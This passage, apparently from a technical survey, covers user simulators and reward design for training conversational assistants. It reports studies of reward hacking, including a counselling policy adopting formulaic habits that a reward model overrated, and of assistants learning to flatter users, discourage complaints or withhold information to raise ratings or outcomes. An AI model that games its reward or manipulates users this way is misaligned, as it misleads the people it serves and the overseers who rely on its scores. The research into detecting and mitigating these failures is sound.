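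### How simulated users differ from people

A simulator avoids the shortage of fresh conversations if it behaves like real users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested whether simulators do so on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an assistant handles airline and shop requests. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same role with the same assistant.

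The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and adjusted without complaint when the assistant made a mistake, whereas people objected. As a result, the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people. The study combined six measures of similarity into a score from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

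In its simulated ratings, GPT-5.1 also overestimated the assistant's overall quality by 18% of the rating scale. Training with one model as both user and judge could therefore make the task too easy and the scores too high. The human participants were also acting, following written instructions about what to buy or cancel, so customers with real problems might differ even more from simulated users.

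Simulated users can make an assistant look better or worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shop customers with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation overestimated the assistant's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. It was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Replacing one simulator with another changed the measured success rate by up to 9 percentage points, more than many of the differences between training methods in this field.

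### Whether the trained policies transfer

A simulator can be unrealistic and still useful for training. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) argues that the ultimate test is whether assistants trained with it do better with people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO, varying only the simulator. The reward was a single score from language-model judges at the end of each conversation. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on real users' messages in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT models.

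In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance, even though it had learned to earn higher rewards from its own simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%, with a margin of error of 3.8 points.

A larger test on recorded requests from real users supported this result. With the simplest role-playing simulator, the trained assistant beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Adding personalities such as "impatient" raised this to 61.3%, and the fine-tuned simulator raised it to 68.4%. A larger fine-tuned simulator raised it to 75.0%, while larger role-playing models gave no clear gain. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage was greatest in creative writing and absent in mathematics and coding, where success depends less on the user's reactions.

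The ranking is surprising because, in the τ-bench study, models fine-tuned to imitate users resembled people less than the best general-purpose models did. The tasks may explain the difference, since a τ-bench customer has to follow a detailed script, which a small fine-tuned model may do badly, while WildChat users write whatever they like. Or resembling people on average may not be what makes a simulator good for training. We know role-play doesn't always fail, because CollabLLM's role-playing simulator produced an assistant that people preferred.

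Testing a policy with a different simulator is a check that takes fewer resources. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained assistants with simulated users who readily gave information, then tested them with users who left things out. Success fell by 11.2 points for a 2-billion-parameter model and by 10.9 points for a 4-billion-parameter model.

The two drops have different causes. The smaller model scored 8.3 points higher with reticent users when it trained with them instead of with forthcoming ones, so most of its drop came from the mismatch between training and test users. For the larger model, the same change under plain GRPO gained only 0.2 points, so its drop came from reticent users being harder to serve. The results for the larger model come from single runs, and no real users took part.

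### Precise estimates of the wrong reward

Even with real users and fresh logs, the reward may not measure what the designers want. Suppose that in the clarifying question example the reward is the user's rating. Users whose problem is solved always give a 1. Among those whose problem is not solved, half still give a 1 if the assistant answered at once, because the answer sounded confident, and all give a 0 if it began with a question. The average ratings are then

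$$\tilde Q(\text{ask}) = 0.62, \qquad \tilde Q(\text{answer}) = 0.38 + 0.62 \times 0.5 = 0.69 .$$

Asking scores 0.24 higher on solved problems but 0.07 lower on ratings. An exact critic of the ratings would correctly predict the −0.07 difference, and a thousand continuations would confirm it. A better estimator is harmful here because it lets training reach the wrong policy in fewer conversations.

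Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking in mental-health counselling in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They used a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences between replies to train a policy, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, that had already been fine-tuned for clinical use. During training, they evaluated the policy on MindEval, a separate test in which a language model plays 50 patients and a judge rates whole conversations from 1 to 6.

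They first trained on single replies. The reward model's score rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", and many asked several questions at once. The rating for natural, unformulaic communication fell the most, from 3.29 at the peak to 2.52 late in training.

Multi-turn training might have prevented this, because the reward model's input then includes the policy's earlier replies, so it could give repetition a lower score. To test this, Baldo and colleagues let the policy write up to four replies per conversation, with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash as the patient. The reward model scored each reply in context, and the average score was the conversation's reward. All replies in a conversation shared one advantage, computed relative to the group mean.

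MindEval scores again rose at first and then declined while the reward kept increasing. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the size of the decline is hard to compare with the single-turn figures. Some of the same habits also appeared, including stacked questions and offers of two options.

Their remedy, Dynalize, changes the reward during training. Every five steps, another language model checks highly rewarded replies for bad habits and writes a penalty for a new one. A judge then applies the penalties to all replies. In single-turn training, this gave a final MindEval score of 3.80 instead of 3.37, and in multi-turn training the score stayed high. Scores from two other judges supported the single-turn result, but no psychologists rated the final policies.

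Retraining the reward model did not solve the problem. The researchers expanded the original set of about 30,000 pairs of replies with about 15,000 more that showed the bad habits. The policy then developed mostly different habits that the new reward model overrated. Both reward models matched about 78.5% of the preferences in a test set, so test accuracy did not reveal the problem.

### Exploiting the critic and exploiting the reward

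The counselling experiment used no critic and computed advantages from sampled rewards, so the policy was exploiting errors in the reward model. A policy that trains on a critic's scores can also exploit errors in the critic. The two problems look alike during training because the number being maximized goes up in both cases, but researchers can distinguish them using new conversations.

| What the policy exploits | Critic's prediction | Reward in new conversations | Independent measure of quality |
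| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in the critic | Rises | Does not rise as predicted | Does not rise as predicted |
| Errors in the reward | Rises, if there is a critic | Rises | Stalls or falls |

If the critic overrates apologies, conversations with many apologies will have lower returns than it predicted. IterPO's next round of logs contains those returns, so the new critic can correct the mistake. Training on sampled rewards avoids this mistake altogether, even if a critic supplies the baseline.

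If the reward itself overrates apologies, the new conversations receive the reward that the critic predicted. More logs, more continuations and a better critic all reproduce the error. Only a measure that the training doesn't use can reveal it, such as a later check on whether the problem stayed solved.

When real users give the reward, the assistant can influence them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies the harm that can result. Over several turns, the assistant might flatter the user early on, or discourage a complaint, and get a better rating at the end. A critic trained on such ratings would correctly credit the early flattery with the later score.

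Outcomes such as sales raise a similar concern. Jiang and colleagues suggest measuring deployed assistants by the number of purchases, but a misleading claim can produce a purchase. In their task of dividing items, the reward counted only the policy's own share. After four rounds of training, the policy disclosed what the items were worth to it in 57% of negotiations, down from 71%. Withholding this information is ordinary in bargaining, and the policy learned to do it without being told, but a customer who asks a shop's assistant for advice may not expect to be bargaining.
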